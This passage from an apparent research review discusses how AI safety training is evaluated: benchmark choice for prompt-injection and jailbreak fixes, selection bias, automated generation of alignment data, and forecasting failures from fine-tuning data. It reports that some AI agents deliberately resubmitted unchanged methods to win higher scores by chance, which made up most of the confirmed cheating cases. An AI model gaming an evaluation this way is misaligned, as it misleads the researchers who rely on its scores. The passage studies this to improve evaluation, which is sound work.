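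The choice of test also affected how good the training looked. One team working on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output, saw scores from only one benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two others for the same failure, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. Three teams working on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, had similar results. If a developer tested the four copies only on held-out prompts from the pool, the filtered copy might look better than it would on prompts from elsewhere.

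Trying many versions and reporting the best inflates the result too. Some agents deliberately resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and this accounted for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that the researchers confirmed. A developer who tries several thresholds or amounts of anchor data could make the same error without meaning to. The final comparison needs prompts that weren't used to choose among the versions.

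In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, and tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model.

A training set not much larger than the invented pool's 1,700 prompts can therefore greatly change a frontier model's behaviour. But the comparison with the released model is generous, because Sonnet 5 chose its examples using the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also measured only ten failures and didn't test whether the improvements would last through further reinforcement learning.

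### Predicting the change from the data

Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest training a model to predict likely failures, so that developers know what to test for. *Alignment Forecasting* tested how well a forecaster can use the training data to predict known failures. Its benchmark has over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a given failure. It covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures, including compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

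Leading language models were poor at this when simply asked for a probability. Their scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every case in which the failure increased got a higher probability than every case in which it didn't. Chen, Lee and colleagues reached 0.80 with a forecaster that combines four numbers:

- how often the failure increased in earlier fine-tuning runs
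- how consistently the dataset encourages that failure, as rated by a language model
- the highest such rating for any of the 16 failures
- how often the model showed the failure before training

A version of the forecaster without access to the dataset scored 0.74, so access to the data helped only moderately. The result is more impressive because the test models were stronger than any used to build the forecaster, and the test datasets were new.

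This forecaster would probably miss the losses that a gap filter might cause. It checks the training data for bad behaviour, but the filtered set in the invented pool consists of good answers about flattery. Refusals are at risk partly because the filter removed 5,880 refusal prompts, which are not in the data the forecaster checks. Its estimates also depend mostly on the dataset and very little on the model, although the filter's effect depends on what the student could already do.

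The definition of an increase is a further obstacle. Chen, Lee and colleagues counted a rise in a failure only if it was statistically significant and also exceeded

μ + Kσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change in that failure when the same model trained on six harmless datasets, and K is a multiplier chosen for each model. This stops the forecaster from blaming a dataset for changes that any fine-tuning would cause. But refusals sometimes disappear after training on harmless data, as they did in Guo and colleagues' experiment. If harmless training raised a model's compliance with harmful requests by 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 and K at 2, a rise of 5 points would count as no increase at all.

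A forecaster for gap filters would need to count any decline relative to the untrained student and take both the dropped and the kept prompts as input. Repeating the four-copy experiment with different students and pools would supply its training examples.
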